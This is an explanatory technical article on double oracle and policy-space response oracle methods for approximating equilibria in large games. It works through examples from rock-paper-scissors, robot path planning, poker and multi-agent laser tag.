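# Policy-space response oracles and double oracle methods for approximating equilibria in large games

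## Games, best responses and the distance from equilibrium

Double oracle methods and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are algorithms for finding approximate equilibria in games that have too many strategies to list. A game is any situation in which several decision-makers act and the result for each depends on what the others do, such as an auction, a negotiation or poker. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The double oracle algorithm, from 2003, starts with a few strategies, solves the small game they form, adds the best responses to that solution and repeats. PSRO, from 2017, does the same with responses that a computer learns through practice.

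### Payoff tables and equilibrium

The simplest description of a game is a table. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game by its players, a set of policies for each player, and a payoff for every player under every combination of policies. A policy, or strategy, is a complete rule for playing the game. Rock-paper-scissors has three simple ones, and the row player's payoffs look like this:

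| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. A buyer and a seller who would both lose if their deal fell through are in a general-sum game. Their interests partly coincide, so each cell of the table has a separate payoff for each of them.

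A player can also use a mixture, which is a probability distribution over policies, and draw one policy from it before play begins. A best response is a policy that earns the most against fixed choices by the other players. Paper is the best response to "always rock" and earns 1. Against the uniform mixture, which plays each move with probability one third, all three policies earn 0 on average, so all are best responses.

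In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response to the others. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to use the uniform mixture. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and policies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix their policies.

### Measuring the distance

Algorithms for large games rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need to know how far off they are. The usual measure, exploitability, asks how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put, and adds up the gains. Write σ for the mixtures the players have chosen, σ₋ᵢ for everyone's mixture except player i's, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. Then

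exploitability(σ) = Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

where the maximum runs over everything player i could play instead, σᵢ′.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock. Each earns 0 and could earn 1 by switching to paper, so the sum of their possible gains is 2, the highest value possible in this game. If both use the uniform mixture, neither can gain and the sum is 0. If both play rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, switching to paper would win half of the games and lose a quarter, for a gain of 0.25 per player and a sum of 0.5. The sum describes the pair of players together. If one always plays rock and the other mixes uniformly, only the second can gain by switching, and the sum is 1.

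Papers report distance from equilibrium in different ways. Lanctot and colleagues use the sum of the players' gains, called NashConv. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction study built on a standard software library for games, divides that sum by the number of players. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) covers only two-player games and takes half the sum. "Always rock" therefore scores 2 as a sum and 1 as an average. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest gain available to any single player, which fits the textbook definition of an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some small amount ε.

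In a very large game nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers use the strongest reply they can find. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the distance from equilibrium, because a true best response would do at least as well. A low estimate may therefore mean that the policy is sound or that the search found only a weak reply.

Rudolph and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, if a strategy's exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than tie against it on average, so long as the players take each seat half of the time. This guarantee does not extend to general-sum games, where a player who follows an equilibrium strategy may do badly when the other players do not follow theirs.

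### Which tables a computer can solve

For a zero-sum table, finding an equilibrium is a linear program: a search for the largest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The row player wants the mixture with the best guaranteed payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and let v be the guarantee. The task is to make v as large as possible subject to

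- p − s ≥ v (the payoff against rock)
- s − r ≥ v (against paper)
- r − p ≥ v (against scissors)

with r, p and s non-negative and adding up to 1. The three left-hand sides add up to 0, so v cannot exceed 0. Setting v = 0 forces p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, hence one third each. A larger table adds unknowns and constraints but leaves the method unchanged, and since 1979 mathematicians have known algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the program.

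The two players can work separately, because each has its own optimisation problem and any solution for one forms an equilibrium with any solution for the other (Moon, 2026, *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*).

General-sum games lack this structure. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently in every case. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for the whole class, which includes computing approximate fixed points of continuous functions. The main reason to believe that the worst cases are intractable is that people have tried for a long time to find such an algorithm and failed. The paper also proves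 the same hardness for approximate equilibria when the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the table grows.

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends the hardness result to games between two teams of two, even though the teams' interests are strictly opposed.

### Hidden information and the number of policies

Linear programming requires a payoff table, which nobody could write down for most games of interest. Poker, for example, unfolds as a tree. A player or chance determines what happens at each branching point, and each path ends in payoffs. Because some information is hidden, a player cannot tell certain points apart. The first player to act sees only their own cards, so they have to follow the same rule whatever the opponent holds. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) groups such indistinguishable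 points into information sets. Other authors use the term "information state" for everything a player knows at a decision point, including their own past actions and observations. A policy must specify an action, or a probability for each action, at every information state.

The payoff table needs a row for each policy that never randomises, and the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of information states. Suppose a player receives one card from a deck of three and can bet or pass. The player has three information states with two actions at each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such policies. With a deck of 52 different cards, there are 52 information states and 2⁵² policies, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

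Games that people play are far larger. Rudolph and colleagues count 6.07 million information states in 3x3 Dark Hex, a game on a nine-cell board in which two players try to connect opposite edges without seeing each other's moves. Zinkevich and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em at about 3.19 × 10¹⁴. For zero-sum games, one can avoid the table by writing a linear program over the game tree. The program's size grows in proportion to the tree, and hold'em has nearly 10¹⁸ game states, so its program is also too large to solve.

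Players can also randomise in two ways in a game tree. They can draw a policy from a mixture once, before play, or follow a policy that gives action probabilities at each information state. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that either method can reproduce the other's results if players never forget what they knew and did. An algorithm may still have to store far more policies with one method than with the other.

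### Learning a best response

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. A learner repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that maps observations to action probabilities, which lets it apply what it has learned to new situations. This matters in a game with millions of information states, most of which will never come up in training.

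Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. This assumption fails when several players learn at once, because each learner's opponents keep changing, but it holds again if the opponents' policies are fixed. Their moves then become another source of chance, like the shuffle of a deck, and Lanctot and colleagues note that computing a best response reduces to a single-agent problem, to which any reinforcement learning algorithm applies. If the opponents use a mixture of policies, the training program draws one at the start of each episode without revealing it to the learner. Any procedure that returns an exact or approximate best response to fixed opponents is called an oracle.

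The easiest opponent to obtain is the learner itself. In self-play, a policy trains against its own latest version, which has worked extremely well in chess and Go. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this method assumes a new version that beats the last one also beats all earlier versions. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption. A learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each policy is a best response to the one before it, yet the exploitability when both players use the same policy stays at 2.

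Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a smooth version, the disc game, in which a policy is a point in a disc and the payoff depends on the angle between two points and on their distances from the centre. The best reply to any point other than the centre lies on the rim, a quarter-turn further round, so a learner that starts on the rim returns to its starting point after four replies. Neural network policies can randomise, but that alone does not make learning converge. According to Rudolph and colleagues, methods that adjust action probabilities step by step generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic in these games unless something is added to stabilise them.

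### Two ways out of the cycle

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, both players choose a best response in each round to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. If both open with rock in rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response for the next two rounds, after which scissors does equally well. Play keeps cycling through the three moves, in longer and longer runs of each, but the averages approach one third each. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the exploitability of the averages tends to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but convergence can be slow. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game in which exploitability falls only in proportion to t^(−1/k) after t rounds. With k = 5, the game has only 31 actions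 per player, and halving the exploitability takes about 32 times as many rounds. When reinforcement learning supplies the best responses, each round requires a full training run.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced, works by reducing regret rather than computing best responses. A player's average regret is how much better they would have done per round, over past rounds, with the best single alternative. CFR keeps a regret tally for each action at each information state, weighted by the probability that play would have reached that state if the player had tried to reach it. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret, so tallies of 3 for betting, 1 for calling and −2 for folding give probabilities of three quarters, one quarter and zero. A player's total regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at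 the information states, so keeping each of those small keeps the total small. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from their average strategies.

Zinkevich and colleagues ran two billion iterations of CFR on a simplified hold'em with 57 million information sets, in under 14 days on four processors. CFR generally converges faster than fictitious play, but it is harder to combine with deep reinforcement learning. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the most direct adaptation has to reweight each sampled game according to its probability, which makes the training signal very noisy, especially in long games. Fictitious play and double oracle need only a best response, which any single-agent learner can approximate.

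## The double oracle algorithm in a robot path-planning game

Double oracle began as a method for robot navigation, with a route planner as the oracle. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considered a robot that must cross a building to reach a goal while an adversary tries to keep it in view. The adversary places a sensor, such as a camera, choosing its position and direction from a known list. The planner has a map and can work out what each placement would cover. The robot cannot detect the sensor, so it gains no useful information on the way and can choose its whole path in advance.

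Each move to an adjacent cell of the map adds a penalty of 1. A cell in the sensor's view adds a further 10 at the edge of the sensor's range, rising to 20 right beside it. The robot's side tries to minimise the total penalty and the adversary tries to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum, with paths as the robot's policies and sensor placements as the adversary's. McMahan and colleagues solved it for a hall at Carnegie Mellon University that they had filled with overturned tables and boxes. The adversary could put the sensor in four positions and point it in eight directions, giving 32 placements. In equilibrium it used four of them 99% of the time, while the robot randomised over several paths.

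The method relies on the assumption that the robot cannot detect sensors. A robot that could tell when it was in view might check a corridor before committing to it, and planning for that possibility is much harder. McMahan and colleagues say that their method gives suboptimal plans in such cases.

### Planning with one oracle

Even a small grid has too many paths to list, but finding the best path against a known mixture of placements is easy. If the adversary watches a cell half of the time, and the cell costs 11 when in view and 1 otherwise, its average cost is 6. A path's expected cost is the sum of its cells' average costs, so the best response is the shortest path on a map of those averages. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds it quickly.

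The first algorithm in the paper uses this oracle for the robot only. It applies Benders' decomposition, a technique from 1962 that splits a large linear program into a small main problem and a subproblem that keeps adding constraints to it:

1. Start with any mixture of placements, find the best path against it and put that path in the robot's population.
2. Solve the game in which the robot has only the paths found so far and the adversary has every placement. This gives a new mixture of placements.
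3. Find the best path against the new mixture. If the population already contains it, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

Step 2 needs a full list of sensor placements. A list of 32 is manageable, but two sensors and 100 possible positions give 4,950 pairs. If a cell's cost is the same whether one sensor or both can see it, the planner cannot add up the two sensors' effects, and each pair needs its own cost map. On the paper's finest grid, 32 cost maps took up about 236 megabytes. At that rate, 4,950 would need about 36 gigabytes, and the test computer had half a gigabyte.

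### Adding the second oracle

Double oracle gives the adversary a population and an oracle too. Write V(p, q) for the expected cost when the robot uses mixture p and the adversary uses mixture q. The algorithm starts with one arbitrary path and one arbitrary placement, then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the restricted game by linear programming, which gives equilibrium mixtures p and q.
2. Find the path r that costs least against q in the full game, and record L = V(r, q).
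3. Find the placement c that costs the robot most against p in the full game, and record U = V(p, c).
4. If U − L is below a chosen tolerance, stop and return p and q. Otherwise add r and c to the populations.

L and U bracket the value of the game, which is the expected cost when both sides play equilibrium strategies. The value cannot be less than L, because the adversary can use q and no path will then cost less than L. Nor can it be more than U, because the robot can use p and no placement will then cost it more. The gap also has a direct meaning:

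U − L = [V(p, q) − V(r, q)] + [V(p, c) − V(p, q)]

The first bracket is the robot's gain from switching to its best response and the second is the adversary's, so the gap equals the summed exploitability of p and q. The algorithm already computes both best responses, so it can measure its exact distance from equilibrium without computing any more.

### Why it ends at an equilibrium

Suppose in some round both r and c are already in the populations. Since p and q form an equilibrium of the restricted game, no path in the robot's population does better against q than p does, so V(r, q) ≥ V(p, q). But r is the best path against q in the full game, so V(r, q) ≤ V(p, q). The two values are therefore equal, and the robot cannot gain by switching to any other path. The same argument applies to the adversary and c. So p and q form an equilibrium of the full game, and U = L.

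Such a round must come eventually, because every other round adds at least one new path or placement and there are finitely many of both. If the algorithm stops earlier, with a gap of ε, neither side can gain more than ε by switching.

With m paths, n placements and one of each at the start, the populations can grow at most m + n − 2 times. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for any starting populations. To speed up solving a series of related inspection games, it uses a model trained on earlier games to choose the starting populations for the next one. A bad choice slows the algorithm but cannot make it accept a wrong answer, since the final check still covers every action in the full game.

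The bound guarantees little because m and n were already too large. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that double oracle is slower than solving the game directly if it ends up adding every strategy, and Zhang and Sandholm prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that it can take exponentially many rounds. In practice, the method is useful when it can stop with small populations.

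### Three strategies out of a hundred

An example is a symmetric game with 100 strategies: rock, paper, scissors and 97 others. Each of the 97 loses 0.5 against rock, paper or scissors and ties against the rest. If both players start with rock, double oracle runs as follows.

| Round | Each player's population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Summed exploitability |
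|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper, earning 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors, earning 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

In round 2 both players stop playing rock, because paper does better than rock against both rock and paper. In round 3 the 97 other strategies would each earn −0.5, so the algorithm stops without adding any of them, having solved a game with 10,000 table entries using a table with nine.

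Solving the smaller table is only part of the work, because an oracle that tries every strategy in turn must still check all 100 in each round. The large savings come when the oracle can find a best response without checking every strategy, as Dijkstra's algorithm does with paths.

Exploitability does not always fall from round to round. If both players start with one of the 97, the best response is rock, paper or scissors, which earns each player 0.5, so the sum is 1. If the oracles return rock, the restricted equilibrium becomes rock against rock, and the sum rises to 2. Over the full run, exploitability is 1, 2, 2, 0. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) handles this by keeping the best lower and upper bounds found so far, along with the strategies that produced them, so that a user who interrupts the algorithm gets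 the best answer to date.

Without the 97 extra strategies, the run from rock is the same, but the algorithm now needs all three strategies in the game. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) says that the method continues until the populations contain the support of an equilibrium, meaning the strategies that the equilibrium plays with positive probability. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors uses all three. Larger games can also require every strategy. In a game with 101 strategies where each beats 50 others and loses to the remaining 50, the only equilibrium mixes all 101 equally, so double oracle has to find every one. Even when the support is small, the run may be long, because the algorithm may add many strategies that the final equilibrium does not use.

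### Running times on the robot's map

The robot game can also be written as a single linear program without listing paths. The unknowns are the adversary's mixture of placements and the expected cost of reaching the goal from each cell. McMahan and colleagues solved this program with CPLEX, a commercial solver, and compared this approach with double oracle on seven versions of the same map. Times are averages over five runs on a 1 GHz Pentium III.

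| Version | Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

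Double oracle was between 12 and 476 times as fast, which supports the paper's claim of a speed-up of at least an order of magnitude. The largest ratios overstate its advantage, because CPLEX was running short of memory on versions C, D and E. The double oracle times also leave out the overhead of calling CPLEX for the small linear programs. Versions A and B are the fairest comparison, with speed-ups of about 30 and 12.

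Versions A and G both have 32 placements and both took 15 rounds, although G has 25 times as many cells. Versions with more placements took more rounds, up to 47 for 328 placements. A finer grid creates many more paths, but most are small variations on the same few routes through the hall, and the algorithm solved the game without them. The finer grid did slow each shortest-path search, and these searches took at least 90% of the running time.

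Double oracle also beat the single-oracle version on all seven problems, by the widest margin where there were many placements, even though its second oracle checked every placement. The experiments therefore show the benefit of a smaller restricted game, but they do not test a fast oracle for an adversary with too many options to list.

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) tests the double oracle algorithm on a game in which a vehicle crosses a road network while an opponent with a limited budget chooses which road segments to attack. Both sides have exponentially many options. The vehicle's oracle is A*, a shortest-path search that uses distance estimates to save time. Finding the opponent's best response is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Knapsack problems are hard in the worst case, but a standard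 algorithm solved the ones in this paper exactly.

On real road maps with up to 56,410 junctions, double oracle took from seconds to a few minutes. On a map of part of eastern Ukraine, it needed 19 rounds for the smallest budget and 49 for the largest, and always finished in under three seconds. Against the largest budget, a vehicle that always took the fastest route would get through 8% of the time, compared with 71% for one using the equilibrium mixture.

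Memory becomes the main constraint when each policy is large. In his 2006 thesis, McMahan applied the algorithm to Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game in which storing one strategy took about 7 megabytes. He capped each population at 55 strategies and merged the least-used ones into a weighted average. With $5 antes, this version came within $0.20 of equilibrium in 130 minutes, while CPLEX took more than four and a half days. Fictitious play did about as well early on, taking 10 minutes to establish which player had the advantage, compared with 11 for the modified double oracle.

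### Nash memory and approximate oracles

Researchers in co-evolution arrived at much the same method. Co-evolutionary algorithms breed two or more populations of candidate solutions and score each candidate by how it does against the others. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a familiar problem in which these algorithms discard traits that have stopped being useful but are needed again later. Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory, also from 2003, keeps useful discoveries in an archive and finds an equilibrium mixture over them. It works for symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games where the players' options or payoffs differ.

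Parallel Nash Memory accepts candidates from any search procedure, including one that may miss the best response, so stopping does not guarantee an exact equilibrium. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses the method to train neural networks that generate data against networks that try to spot fakes. It calls the end point a resource-bounded equilibrium, meaning that neither side can find an improvement with the computing power it has. If each oracle always comes within ε of the true best response, the result is still an ε-approximate equilibrium.

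*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) shows what happens when a learned oracle has no such bound. In its game, attackers move through a graph towards flags while defenders try to tag them. The attackers choose among three fixed movement rules. The defenders have only one rule, but before play starts their side can hide parts of the graph from each defender, which changes how they move. In one case, a defender stood still because it could not see the attacker, which left it in the right place to make the tag.

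The attackers' oracle is exact because it compares only three rules. The defence can hide parts of the graph in far too many ways to compare, so its oracle is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on simulated games, that removes one location at a time. On a 12-location grid, double oracle cut the expected number of captures from 1 to 0. On a 200-location street map, it cut the average over ten random starting positions from 1.40 to 0.65.

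The exact attackers' oracle still gives a valid upper bound on captures, up to simulation error, because no attacking rule can do better against the defence's mixture. There is generally no matching lower bound, because the learned oracle may overlook a better defence. The algorithm therefore stops when the value of the restricted game levels off, and Frost and colleagues claim only an "empirical equilibrium". In some trials they found no improvement and could not tell whether one existed. But when the result is zero captures, it is a true equilibrium, provided that the simulated payoffs are accurate, because captures cannot fall below zero.

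## Policy-space response oracles in laser tag and Leduc poker

A route planner can find the robot's best path in seconds, but most games with hidden information and many moves have no comparable tool. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the planner with deep reinforcement learning in a method called PSRO. They tested it on small video games, including one of laser tag, and on Leduc poker, a miniature form of hold'em. Agents that learn side by side can become so used to each other that they play badly with anyone else. Besides finding an equilibrium, the team hoped to prevent this problem by training agents against a mixture of policies.

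### The PSRO loop

PSRO keeps a population of policies for each player and a table of what every combination of them earns. This table is the restricted game, and since its payoffs come from simulation, researchers also call it an empirical game. Each population starts with one policy, which acts at random. The program then repeats four steps, which together make up an epoch:

1. For every combination of policies that has no entry in the table yet, play many games and record each player's average payoff.
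2. From the table, compute a meta-strategy for each player, which is a mixture over that player's population. The rule that does this is the meta-strategy solver.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Before each training game, draw the other players' policies from their meta-strategies and keep them fixed until the game ends.
4. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 1.

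The first step takes more computation as the populations grow. Adding one policy per player to a two-player table with K rows and K columns creates 2K + 1 new cells, and a table for n players with K policies each has Kⁿ cells. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues ran PSRO for at most 20 epochs, which gives up to 21 policies per player. A table of that size has 441 cells with two players and 9,261 with three.

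Bighashdel and colleagues list three ways in which PSRO generalises double oracle:

- The new policy can respond to any mixture over the population, whereas double oracle always uses the restricted game's Nash equilibrium.
- The oracle can be any search or learning procedure, including one that finds only an approximate best response.
- The payoffs in the restricted game can be estimates from simulation.

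This freedom weakens the guarantees. PSRO still converges if the game is finite, the solver computes a Nash equilibrium, and the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. But convergence may take far more epochs than is practical.

### Older methods as special cases

Much of PSRO's appeal is that one loop covers several older algorithms, which differ only in the meta-strategy. To include methods with no population, Lanctot and colleagues let the meta-strategy put weight on the policy an opponent is still training, as well as on its K stored policies.

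| Method | Weight on the opponent's K stored policies | Weight on the policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | None | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 1 on the newest, 0 on the others | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/K on each | 0 |
| Double oracle (two players) | A Nash equilibrium of the restricted game | 0 |

In independent learning, all the players learn at once and treat one another as part of the environment. Iterated best response trains against a fixed opponent, but uses only the opponent's latest policy, so it cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play and double oracle both keep earlier policies, but fictitious play weights them all equally, however badly they do against the others.

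### Payoffs from simulation

Researchers had been using empirical game-theoretic analysis to build games from simulations for more than fifteen years before PSRO. The approach suits situations that are easy to simulate but hard to write down as a payoff table, such as a market with many traders. An analyst runs a few strategies against each other, treats the average results as the payoffs of a small game and looks for its equilibria. The earliest published example that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) could find for their survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* is William Walsh's 2001 dissertation on bidding strategies in auctions that form supply chains.

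In this early work people usually wrote the strategies by hand, so the analysis covered only strategies they had thought of. In 2006 Phelps and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find new bidding strategies. In 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train strategies for a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can make and accept offers at any time. Their method was essentially double oracle with a learned oracle, eight years before PSRO, and it produced strategies that beat the best hand-written ones.

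Bighashdel and colleagues describe the learning in the 2009 study as tabular, with a separate value stored for every situation. Wellman and colleagues say more specifically that it used tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the possible situations and stores a value for each grid cell. Nearby situations share cells, so the learner can generalise between them, though much less flexibly than a neural network. Lanctot and colleagues present PSRO as a continuation of this work with deep networks and more epochs. According to Wellman and colleagues, PSRO's main conceptual addition was the freedom to choose the meta-strategy solver.

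Estimated payoffs bring in an error that the robot game did not have. With too few simulated games, luck can make a combination of strategies look like an equilibrium when it is not. Wellman and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. Suppose payoffs span a range c and the table has N of them. To get all N within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate each combination

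m = c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

times. An equilibrium of the estimated table is then close to one of the true restricted game, where no player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another policy in the population.

In two-player Leduc poker a hand can win or lose up to 13 chips, so c = 26. With 441 payoffs, an error of 0.1 chips and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 330,000 hands per cell. It assumes the largest possible variance, and bounds that use the actual variance can be much lower. Halving the permitted error always requires at least twice as many games, and four times as many by this formula. Poker hands take little computation to simulate, but a single run of one trading game described by Wellman and colleagues took seven hours of processor time.

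### Why every policy keeps some probability

When a reply can be trained against any mixture of policies, it is not obvious which mixture to choose. Lanctot and colleagues objected to both established options. Double oracle trains each reply against an equilibrium, which may use only a few policies. In a zero-sum game, the reply then gets no practice in situations that those policies never lead to. For example, a poker policy whose training opponents never raise with a weak hand will not learn how to answer such a raise. Games with more players or partly shared interests can also have several equilibria, and the reply fits only the one that the solver happens to return.

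Fictitious play trains against every policy in the population, but it is slow to change how much weight each one gets. For example, if each population contains rock and paper, paper earns 0.5 against the uniform mixture and scissors earns 0, so fictitious play uses a whole training run to learn a second copy of paper.

Their compromise was a meta-strategy that favours the policies doing well in the restricted game but gives every policy a minimum probability. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets this minimum, so that each of K + 1 policies gets at least γ/(K + 1).

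The new solver they designed for this, projected replicator dynamics, adapts a model of evolution in which strategies that do better than average become more common. Let x and y be the two players' mixtures, and let A and B be their payoff tables. The probabilities of the k-th policies change at the rates

dxₖ/dt = xₖ [ (Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy ]

dyₖ/dt = yₖ [ (xᵀB)ₖ − xᵀBy ]

In the first equation, (Ay)ₖ is what policy k earns against the opponent's mixture, and xᵀAy is what the player's whole mixture earns. The second does the same for the other player. A policy's probability rises if it beats the average and falls if it does not. The solver takes small steps of size δ and corrects the result each time:

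x ← P(x + δ dx/dt)

The projection P leaves the mixture unchanged if every policy's probability is at or above the floor. Otherwise, it replaces the mixture with the nearest one that meets this condition.

In the rock-and-paper example with γ = 0.4, the floor is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Starting from half and half, rock earns −0.5 against the opponent's mixture and paper earns 0.5, for an average of 0. Rock's probability falls at a rate of 0.25, so a step of 0.01 takes it from 0.5 to 0.4975. It keeps falling until it reaches 0.2, where the projection holds it. The best response to this mixture is scissors, which earns 0.6, so the solver adds a new policy. Double oracle would also have added scissors, but after training against paper alone. If γ were above two thirds, paper would again be the best response and the solver would behave like fictitious play.

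Wellman and colleagues see a second benefit in how the method limits changes to the training target between epochs, which makes a new policy less likely to lose what the last one learned. They also cite evidence from 2010 that responding to an equilibrium is not always the best way to build a population. In a simple auction game, adding even random strategies could speed up the search substantially.

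### Deep Cognitive Hierarchies

Ordinary PSRO trains one generation of policies at a time and may start each from scratch. In a video game, a policy that starts from scratch has to relearn how to move around before it can learn anything about its opponents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH). They took the name from a model in behavioural economics in which people at each level of reasoning respond to a mixture of those at lower levels.

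The user sets the number of levels in advance. Level 0 is the random policy. For each player at each higher level, a separate process trains one policy in parallel with the others, so two players and ten levels require 20 processes. Each process keeps copies of the other policies at its own level and below, and trains against a mixture of them while updating its own player's meta-strategy. It periodically saves its work to a shared disk and loads the latest versions of the other policies.

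The copies are always slightly out of date, and a policy at level 5 may train against level 4 before level 4 has learned much. DCH therefore only approximates PSRO and lacks its convergence guarantee.

DCH also doesn't use a payoff table. After each game, a process receives only the result of the policy it just played against the opponents it met. It uses these results to keep a running average for each policy and adjusts the meta-strategy accordingly. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they played. The minimum probability also helps keep the averages current by ensuring that the process continues to play every policy.

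With K policies for each of n players, PSRO's payoff table has Kⁿ entries. DCH runs nK processes, each storing up to nK policies and n meta-strategies with at most about K entries each, for a total of order n²K². For five players with ten policies each, that is roughly 2,500 items instead of 100,000. For two players, DCH stores more items than PSRO's table, 4K² against K², and most of them are neural networks, which are far larger than payoffs. The memory saving therefore matters only in games with several players, and the reason to use DCH in the two-player experiments was speed.

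### Independent learners in laser tag

The laser tag game takes place on a small grid with walls. A player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind, and can move, turn or fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting the opponent twice earns a point and sends them back to a starting position. The opponent loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

To find out whether players had learned to play the game or only to play with each other, Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training run several times with different random seeds. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, for 100 episodes per pair, and entered the two players' combined score in a table. The diagonal shows partners from the same run, and the other cells show strangers. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

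R = (D − O) / D

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" introduced the term joint-policy correlation for the way independent learners overfit to their training partners. On the smallest laser tag map, these learners scored 30.44 with their training partners and 20.03 with agents from other training runs, a proportional loss of R = 10.41/30.44, or 34.2%. The agents from other runs had learned in the same way, on the same map and for the same length of time.

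The team ran the same test on two larger laser tag maps and on two other games. In gathering, players earn one point per apple they collect. In pathfinding, the two players score when both have reached their destinations.

| Game and map | Independent: same run | Independent: strangers | Loss | DCH, level 10: same run | DCH, level 10: strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
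| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13.1% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | None |

For small3, the table gives losses calculated from the average scores. Lanctot and colleagues report 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match those averages. With either set of figures, DCH removes most of the loss on all three maps. On small4, where players can see the least of the map, players from different DCH runs scored nearly three times as much together as players from different runs of independent learning.

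Independent learners show almost no loss in gathering and pathfinding. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination, since a player can pick apples or walk to a destination in much the same way whoever else is there. DCH therefore had little loss to reduce, and its players scored about 5% less than independent ones in gathering and 17% less in pathfinding. The comparison also favours DCH in one respect, because it trained 20 policies per run, compared with two for independent learning.

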